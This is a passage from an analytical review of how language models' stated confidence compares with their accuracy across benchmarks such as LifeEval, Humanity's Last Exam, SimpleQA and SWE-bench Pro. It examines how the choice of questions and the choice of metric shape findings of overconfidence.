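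### Choosing a measure of difficulty

An evaluator of language models has several ways to decide which questions are hard.

| Basis for difficulty | Same chance errors as the measured accuracy? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers in the same run | Yes | The result is circular |
| The model's answers in separate runs | No | Requires repeated testing |
| Other models' answers | No | Favors questions that mislead many models |
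| Human ratings or exam level | No | May not match what is hard for a model |
| Known probabilities | No | Available for few kinds of question |

Using other models' answers to measure difficulty removes the effect of the tested model's luck, but not of errors that models share. If most models believe the same misconception, a question about it will look hard, and the tested model will probably be confident and wrong. A question with a mistake in its answer key will also look hard. Choosing questions that other models miss is similar to choosing city pairs on which the soccer cue fails. Benchmark developers do this deliberately when they keep only questions that existing models get wrong.

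Human ratings of difficulty do not depend on any model's answers, but a question that is hard for people may be easy for a model. In *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians* (Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel, 2017), 410 people solved anagrams at up to three levels of difficulty that the experimenters had set in advance. Participants were underconfident about the easy level and became overconfident as the task got harder, so this shift appears even when difficulty is not defined by wrong answers. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues also note that a task may be hard for someone with low ability and easy for someone with high ability.

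Whether someone can recognize the difficulty before answering matters as much as how the evaluator measures it. In the example with random error, the model cannot tell all the hard questions from the easy ones, so it is overconfident on the hard ones even when perfectly calibrated overall. If a question is visibly hard, for example because it asks for a very precise estimate, the model could lower its confidence. Overconfidence on such questions is ordinary miscalibration within a group that anyone can identify in advance.

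### Eleven models on six tests

The study by Michael and colleagues, the source of the life-expectancy results in an earlier section, is the most detailed test of the hard-easy effect in language models covered here. They preregistered their main analyses. They asked eleven models to state their confidence on six sets of questions and reported an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. Averaging the published results over questions gives 81% and 72%, which is the same overconfidence of 9 points.

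That average conceals large differences between tests. The table gives averages over the eleven models, calculated from the results for each model.

| Test | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82.0% | 92.4% | 10.5 |
| LSAT-AR (logic problems) | 58.6% | 84.0% | 25.5 |
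| LifeEval (age at death) | 53.4% | 60.6% | 7.2 |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 52.1% | 68.9% | 16.8 |

Every model except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was underconfident on the two easiest tests. Llama 3.1 8B was slightly overconfident on both. An evaluator who used only those two tests would have concluded that current models are underconfident.

Difficulty does not explain all the differences. Overconfidence was higher on BoolQ than on LifeEval, although BoolQ was much easier. On HaluEval, the models rated answers that the researchers supplied, about half of which were false, so the 52% accuracy reflects the choice of answers and not the models' ability. The models also reported confidence differently across tests, dividing 100% among all the options on SciQ, SAT-EN and LSAT-AR but giving a single number for their answer on BoolQ. Dividing the total may encourage a model to leave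 some probability for the other options, which could contribute to the underconfidence on the two easiest tests.

All eleven models answered the same logic problems. Four of them (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) got 95% to 97% right with an average confidence of 94%, so they were underconfident by about 2 points on average. The other seven got 29% to 45% right with an average confidence of 78%, so they were overconfident by 41 points on average. A newer model can therefore look much less overconfident than an older one mainly because it answers more questions correctly, even if its stated confidence barely changes.

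The logic results cover 86 of the original 230 problems, because Michael and colleagues kept only questions for which every model gave a usable response. If hard problems were more likely to produce incomplete responses, these exclusions would have made the remaining set easier. The comparison of tests was also exploratory, since the tests differ in much more than difficulty.

### Difficulty from life tables

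Michael and colleagues created LifeEval, the test containing the life-expectancy questions, to vary difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same. For example, the model guesses the age at death of an American man who has lived to at least 25, and its guess has to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, depending on the question. A wider range makes the question easier.

US Social Security life tables give the true probability for any guess. For a person of known sex who has reached age $a$, the chance of dying within $r$ years of a guess $k$ is

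$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,d_i ,$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$ and $d_i$ is the chance of dying at age $i$ after reaching it. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the highest probability that any guess could achieve. It does not depend on the model's answers, and the score for each guess is a known probability instead of a single right or wrong outcome. This removes the linear dependency that affects ordinary tests. The preregistered plan was to score each guess as right or wrong, so the use of true probabilities is a change from that plan, but one that reduces noise.

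On the hardest questions, with a range of one year, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right, so they were overconfident by 24.6 points. On the easiest questions, with a range of 20 years, they stated an average confidence of 80.5%, but the true chance was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by 11.5 points. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the true chance rose by 82 points, while the models' confidence rose by only 46.

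Each question states the range, so the models had the information needed to identify the harder questions. This makes LifeEval better evidence of real miscalibration than a comparison based on wrong answers. Some of the effect may still come from the limits of the confidence scale, because when the true chance of a correct answer is near 10%, stated confidence can be too high by much more than it can be too low.

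The effect was much stronger in some models than in others. The slope in the table is the increase in overconfidence for each unit increase in difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence changes as much as the true chance does, while a slope near 1 means that confidence hardly changes. The last column shows the share of responses that appeared to use specific values from the life tables.

| Model | Type | Slope | Strong evidence of recalled values |
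|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.053 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.092 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 0.189 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 0.192 | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 0.327 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.604 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.782 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 0.874 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.941 | 9.9% |
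| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 0.996 | 0% |

The average slope was 0.168 for the models that Michael and colleagues classified as reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and true probability was higher for the reasoning models, at 0.94 compared with 0.48.

Recalled life tables could explain part of this advantage. The two models with the smallest slopes also appeared to use the tables most often. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a slope of only 0.180 with almost no sign of recall. Among responses with no evidence of recall, the averages were 0.197 and 0.728, nearly the same as before. This check is rough because it leaves only 35 to 45 responses each for DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-o3, and because Claude Sonnet 4, one of the tested models, judged which responses showed recall.

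Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, but noise alone does not explain the weakest models' results well. If a model's stated confidence varied randomly around the true chances, most of the error would average out within each range of years. But Claude Haiku 3's slope indicates that its average confidence stayed near 80% on easy and hard questions alike. The more direct explanation is that it barely used the stated range when choosing its confidence.

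### Exam levels and confidence without an answer

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured difficulty by exam level in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*. They tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU. The expert questions came from GPQA, a set of difficult questions written by people who had a PhD or were studying for one.

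They report that the models, like the people in *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008), overestimated their performance on hard tasks and underestimated it on easy ones, but that the models' confidence changed less with difficulty. The models and the people answered different questions, so this comparison of their sensitivity to difficulty is only approximate. Exam level was also an imperfect guide to how hard the questions were for the models. When asked for an answer and a confidence together, Claude 3 Sonnet got 48.7% of high-school physics questions right and 52.0% of college ones.

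Xu and colleagues also tested whether answering a question makes a model more confident. In their method, the model reads ten questions and, without answering them, estimates how many it could answer correctly. It answers the questions in a separate prompt. The table compares this method with two others. In one, the model gives an answer and a confidence for each question. In the other, a "quiz", it answers ten questions and then estimates its score. All values are percentages, and accuracy is for the single-question prompts.

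| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE, single question | ECE, quiz | ECE, estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, high-school biology | 90.0 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, high-school biology | 89.7 | 2.3 | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o, high-school biology | 94.8 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3-70B, expert chemistry | 30.6 | 50.7 | 47.2 | 22.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, expert chemistry | 32.2 | 51.8 | 52.8 | 21.7 |
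| GPT-4o, expert chemistry | 35.0 | 48.5 | 30.6 | 16.1 |

The quiz is the fairer comparison because it also pools ten questions into one estimate. Compared with the quiz, estimating without answering roughly halved the error in expert chemistry for all three models and slightly increased it in high-school biology.

In college biology, the new method raised the ECE to 17.1 points for both Llama-3-70B and Claude 3 Sonnet. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but accuracy partly reveals the direction. Llama-3-70B got 10% of those questions wrong, and overconfidence cannot contribute more to the ECE than the share of wrong answers, so at least 7 of its 17.1 points must come from underconfidence. For these two models, the method appears to have lowered confidence on most questions, which reduces ECE on hard tests and increases it on easy ones. Only GPT-4o's confidence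 became clearly more sensitive to difficulty.

The paper reports that the method cut GPT-4o's average ECE by 58.4% compared with single questions, but its averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet appear to be swapped. Recalculating GPT-4o's average from the nine sets of questions gives a fall from 23.2 to 13.2 points, a 43% reduction.

### Overconfidence without a crossover

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found a partly different pattern. They generated yes-or-no reasoning problems that were unlikely to be in the training data and gave them to five models. All five were overconfident by 20 to 60 percentage points. People who answered a subset of the problems were 70% confident on average and 66% accurate.

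Sun and colleagues grouped the answers by stated confidence instead of difficulty. People were right 81% of the time when they stated 100% confidence and 54% of the time when they stated 50%. Their accuracy rose only about half as much as their confidence. The same pattern appears in the earlier example with random error, where accuracy rises from 0.6 to 0.8 as reported confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

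For GPT-4o and GPT-o1, when confidence was 10 points lower, accuracy was about 25 points lower, so overconfidence was about 15 points greater. Random error around the true chance of a correct answer has the opposite effect, because it makes accuracy vary less than confidence. The two models' confidence covered too narrow a range and was too high throughout, by 14 to 20 points even when they were fully confident.

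Greater overconfidence at lower confidence is consistent with a hard-easy effect if the models were less confident on harder problems. However, the results do not show the underconfidence on easy questions that Michael and colleagues found. This may be because none of the problem sets were as easy as SciQ or SAT-EN, where average accuracy was above 94%. Grouping by confidence can also hide this underconfidence, because each confidence level may combine easy questions with hard ones.

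## How the choice of benchmark questions shapes headline findings

Some of the best-known findings of overconfidence come from tests whose developers kept questions that earlier models got wrong. That selection lowers accuracy by design. Confidence falls with it only if a model can detect that the remaining questions are hard.

### What a filter does to a calibrated model

Suppose two models each state 80% confidence on every question in a large pool and get 80% right, so both are perfectly calibrated. A developer then builds a benchmark from only the questions the first model got wrong. The first model has 0% accuracy on this benchmark, so it looks overconfident by 80 points. The second model's result depends on how often the two models miss the same questions. If both have accuracy $a$ on the full pool (here 0.8) and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the second model's accuracy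 on the benchmark is $a(1-\rho)$, so it looks overconfident by $a\rho$.

| Correlation with the filter's errors | Accuracy on kept questions | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 80 points |
| 0.5 | 40% | 40 points |
| 0.25 | 60% | 20 points |
| 0 | 80% | 0 points |

The filter model recovers some accuracy in a new run if its answers vary between attempts. A later, better model is affected less. If it states 90% confidence on every question in the pool, gets 90% right, and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the filter's, it gets 60% of the kept questions right and looks overconfident by 30 points. Comparing old and new models on such a test therefore favors the new ones, even when all are calibrated on the pool.

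Filtering also raises the share of questions with a wrong answer key. Suppose 5 of 100 submitted questions have a wrong key and the filtering model answers 80% of the others correctly. It misses 19 sound questions and appears to miss all 5 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21% unless reviewers remove them. A model that confidently gives the right answer to a faulty question is marked wrong and counts as overconfident.

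### Humanity's Last Exam

The developers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tested every submission on several leading models. A short-answer question passed only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Experts then reviewed these, and 2,500 became the public test. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the HLE paper, acknowledges that low accuracy is partly by design. It attributes the few right answers partly to models answering inconsistently between runs.

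Models give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer, and Phan and colleagues count a missing confidence as 100%. They measure RMS calibration error using the default settings of an existing implementation. They do not specify the bins, but the choice of bins matters little when confidence is far above accuracy nearly everywhere.

The table compares the reported errors with the error of a model that has the same accuracy but always states 100% confidence. The last four rows come from the Scale Labs leaderboard as of late November 2026. Scale AI, one of the test's two developers, publishes that leaderboard.

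| Model | Accuracy | Reported error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second place | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| First place | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

Calibration error fell by 50 points from GPT-4o to the first-place model, while accuracy rose by 52. The error would have fallen by about as much if the stated confidence had stayed almost equally high. The second-place model, however, matches Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's accuracy with a calibration error 31 points lower. The choice of questions cannot explain that difference, because both models answer the same questions equally well.

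Accuracy is higher still on HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions that the developers released in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 80.2% of them correctly. Since its stated confidence cannot exceed 100%, its average overconfidence there cannot exceed 19.8 points. In the same month, the developers replaced some easy questions with harder ones in HLE-Rolling, a continually updated version of the test, so an unchanged model could look more overconfident after the update.

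The filter alone could make a calibrated model look very overconfident, but it probably doesn't account for all of o1's overconfidence in the first results. The o1 model stated an average confidence of 93% on HLE. A calibrated model gets 7% of its answers wrong at that confidence, so it would need about 186,000 submissions to produce 13,000 failures. With 70,000 submissions, a calibrated model's average confidence on 13,000 failures could be at most 81%. The calculation is rough because the multiple-choice rule let through some questions that a model had answered correctly, and because the reviewers may have kept questions on which models were especially confident.

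### The same models on easy questions

Giving the same models an easy test provides better evidence. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the HLE prompt and scoring to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model | HLE: accuracy | HLE: confidence | HLE: error | GSM8K: accuracy | GSM8K: confidence | GSM8K: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
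| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 96.4% | 100% | 4 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 96.9% | 99% | 3 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 96.7% | 84% | 24 |

Reporting only one of these tests gives a very different picture of o1. But o1's confidence was just 7 points lower on questions that usually require graduate training than on grade-school problems. The two kinds of question are easy to tell apart in advance, so o1's failure to lower its confidence further is real miscalibration and not a product of the filter.

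o3 was overconfident by 35 points on HLE and underconfident by 13 on GSM8K, so a test with 27% HLE questions and 73% GSM8K questions would show no overall overconfidence. Its lower error on HLE is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears. When Han and colleagues replaced o3's stated confidences with random numbers from 0 to 100, the error rose only from 34 to 36. On GSM8K, asking o3 to explain its confidence reduced its error from 24 to 9, although it did not give the explanations.

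Some of the reported HLE errors are slightly too low. An RMS error cannot be below the average overconfidence on the same answers, which for o1 is 93 − 8 = 85 points, yet the reported error is 83. The figures for o4-mini are too low by a similar amount. Leaving the most confident 5% or so of the answers out of the sum, while still dividing by the full number, would produce such shortfalls. They are too small to change the conclusions.

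### SimpleQA

SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions, has a milder filter. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had the question writers look at responses from four OpenAI models, usually all versions of GPT-4, and keep a question only if at least one response was wrong.

If each of the four responses had an independent 80% chance of being right, a rule that keeps questions with at least one wrong response would keep 59% of the questions, and the four responses would be 66% accurate on them. If the rule required all four responses to be wrong, their accuracy would be zero. But versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the milder rule's effect is closer to the strict rule's than it would be if the responses were independent.

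Wei and colleagues checked whether SimpleQA's questions were hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and GPT-4o got 38.2%, so they concluded that the test is probably hard for leading models in general. That conclusion is reasonable, but Claude's low score would also occur if models tended to miss the same questions, so it doesn't show that SimpleQA resembles the factual questions people usually ask.

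"Measuring short-form factuality in large language models" presents two measures of calibration as diagrams, with no numerical calibration error in the main text. The first used the models' stated confidence, sorted into 15 equal-width bins, and the four OpenAI models tested were consistently overconfident. For the second, each question was asked 100 times, the share of the most common answer was used as the confidence, and the results were sorted into 30 equal-mass bins. On this measure, o1-preview's confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

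The filter may have contributed to the overconfidence in the first diagram, but it cannot explain why the second looks so different, because both use the same questions. Selecting questions against GPT-4 also did not make every later measurement show overconfidence. The number of bins is unlikely to explain the difference either, because no choice of bins can remove overconfidence that is present throughout. The diagrams differ mainly in the source of the confidence.

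Newer models still have large calibration errors on SimpleQA, with ECEs from about 0.2 to 0.5 in the 2026 results of Wang, Xiao and colleagues described earlier. The results again depend on how confidence is measured. GPT-5.4 had a larger error than Claude Opus 4.6 when the models stated their confidence, but a smaller one when confidence was measured by agreement among replies.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

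OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an influential comparison of the model's calibration before and after post-training. On a subset of MMLU, its ECE was 0.007 when it had been trained only to predict text and 0.074 after post-training. The report's calibration diagrams pool the probabilities of all four answer letters. If the unchosen options halve the error, as they do under the conditions described earlier, 0.074 would correspond to overconfidence of about 15 percentage points in the chosen answers.

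Both versions answered the same questions, so a change in the mix of subjects cannot explain the contrast, but pooling subjects could still exaggerate it. Suppose that, at the same stated confidence, the first version is overconfident by 0.05 in half of the subjects and underconfident by 0.05 in the other half. These errors cancel, so its pooled ECE is zero. If post-training then raises confidence by 0.05 everywhere without changing the answers, the errors become 0.10 and zero, and the pooled ECE rises to 0.05. The rise in confidence is real, but the average error within subjects is 0.05 both before and after.

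An easy test can also understate how much post-training increases overconfidence. A model that gets 86% of the questions right cannot be overconfident by more than 14 percentage points on average, even if post-training makes it certain of every answer. A harder test would raise this limit, so it could show more of the increase.

Post-training can change a model's answers as well as its confidence. If confidence rises from 80% to 90% while accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, overconfidence grows by only 5 points. To isolate the change in confidence, an evaluator could compare the model before and after post-training only on questions where both versions choose the same answer. Those questions would probably be easier than the rest, so the result would not describe the full test.

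The contrast in GPT-4 is older evidence from one model, and some later results differ. Tao and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3 on MMLU-Pro, using ten bins, and found that the post-trained versions had lower ECE than the base versions. This held whether confidence was measured by token probabilities, by the number the model stated, or by another model's judgment of how much doubt the answer's wording expressed.

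Unlike OpenAI's, their comparison used the average token probability over a whole written response, including brief reasoning, instead of the probability of an answer letter. It also excluded responses that did not follow the required format. Base models are generally worse at following instructions, so the two versions may have contributed answers to different sets of questions, which could account for some of the difference.

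### A rate that counts only failures

The HLE leaderboard has described high calibration error together with low accuracy as strong evidence of hallucination (invented answers). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that a model that is always right but always states 0% confidence would have a calibration error of 100%. Counting wrong answers is more direct, but the resulting rate depends on the denominator.

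Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested models on 6,000 factual questions from 42 topics, with instructions to admit ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer. Their "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partly correct answers} + \text{abstentions}} .$$

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which developed the benchmark, reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The share of all its responses that were wrong is lower and depends on its accuracy. That share would be 35% if accuracy were 40%, and 18% if accuracy were 70%.

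Two invented models show how much the denominator matters. Each receives the same 1,000 questions.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 400 |
| Wrong | 120 | 180 |
| Abstained | 80 | 420 |
| Hallucination rate | 60% | 30% |
| Wrong answers per 1,000 questions | 120 | 180 |
| Share of attempted answers that are wrong | 13% | 31% |

A model can have a hallucination rate twice as high as another's and still give a third fewer wrong answers. The SimpleQA results of Wei and colleagues show a similar reversal. If the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers and unattempted questions combined, their counts give 84% for o1-preview and 69% for o1-mini. But o1-preview answered only 48.1% of all questions wrongly, compared with 63.4% for o1-mini.

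The model with the higher rate may not be the one more inclined to guess, because each model's rate is calculated over different questions. Suppose Model Y also misses the 200 questions that Model X misses, and gives wrong answers to 160 of them. Y fails on another 400 questions that X answers correctly, and gives wrong answers to 20 of those. Y's overall rate is then 30%, compared with 60% for X, but on the 200 questions both models miss, Y guesses wrongly 80% of the time and X 60%.

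A high hallucination rate is also compatible with perfect calibration. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, states 80% confidence and always answers, all its failures are wrong answers, so its hallucination rate is 100%. Answering would still be the right policy under the benchmark's main score, which adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer.

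The rate has an advantage over accuracy in that adding questions a model answers correctly doesn't change it, so a developer cannot lower it by padding the test with easy questions. Jackson and colleagues screened their questions for difficulty on models from many laboratories. Removing questions that a model gets right doesn't change its rate either, but the screening matters if it favors questions that models tend to guess at over questions that they tend to decline as too hard.

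### Agents that predict their own success

Agents take many steps to complete a task, and their confidence is about whether the whole attempt succeeds. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent built on the same model then reviewed each proposed solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

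| Model | Tasks completed | Average prediction after the attempt | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 38 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 34 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 55 points |

With 100 tasks, the standard error of each success rate is less than 5 points, so chance cannot explain these gaps. Binning cannot explain them either, because the gaps are between overall averages.

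Task difficulty affects the size of the gaps. If GPT-5.2-Codex still predicted 73% success on an easier set and completed 73% of the tasks, it would look well calibrated. A low success rate also leaves more room for overconfidence than for underconfidence. The results therefore do not show that agents overestimate their success rates by 34 to 55 points on programming work in general.

But the reviewing agents could inspect both the code and the proposed solution, and their predictions still barely separated successes from failures, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58 (0.50 is random guessing). Task selection does not account for such poor use of relevant evidence, although the agents could not run the tests, and some flaws may be impossible to find without doing so.

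Kaddour and colleagues also report that 62% of predictions on failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of predictions on successful tasks were below 30%. This comparison is weaker evidence of overconfidence than the averages because it groups predictions by outcome, and even a calibrated predictor looks overconfident on the tasks that failed.

In predictions made during the attempts, the average was 58% when Claude Opus 4.5 had taken a quarter of its steps, which is overconfident by 31 points. At three quarters, the average was 17%, which is underconfident by 10 points, although the paper's abstract describes all its results as overconfident. The tasks and the success rate were the same throughout, so hard tasks alone do not determine whether an agent looks overconfident. The later predictions were not more informative, however. Confidence fell by similar amounts on successes and failures,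 and the AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, again on the same tasks. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new instruction lowered predictions almost equally on successes and failures, and Platt scaling of the original predictions did better, with an ECE of 0.01. Even with a single bin, a calibrated predictor with this success rate would have an ECE of 0.04 on average by chance, so the lower figure may partly result from fitting the correction to the same 100 tasks. The correction would also need refitting for easier tasks, because lowering predictions to match a 35% success rate would make the agent underconfident where it usually succeeds.
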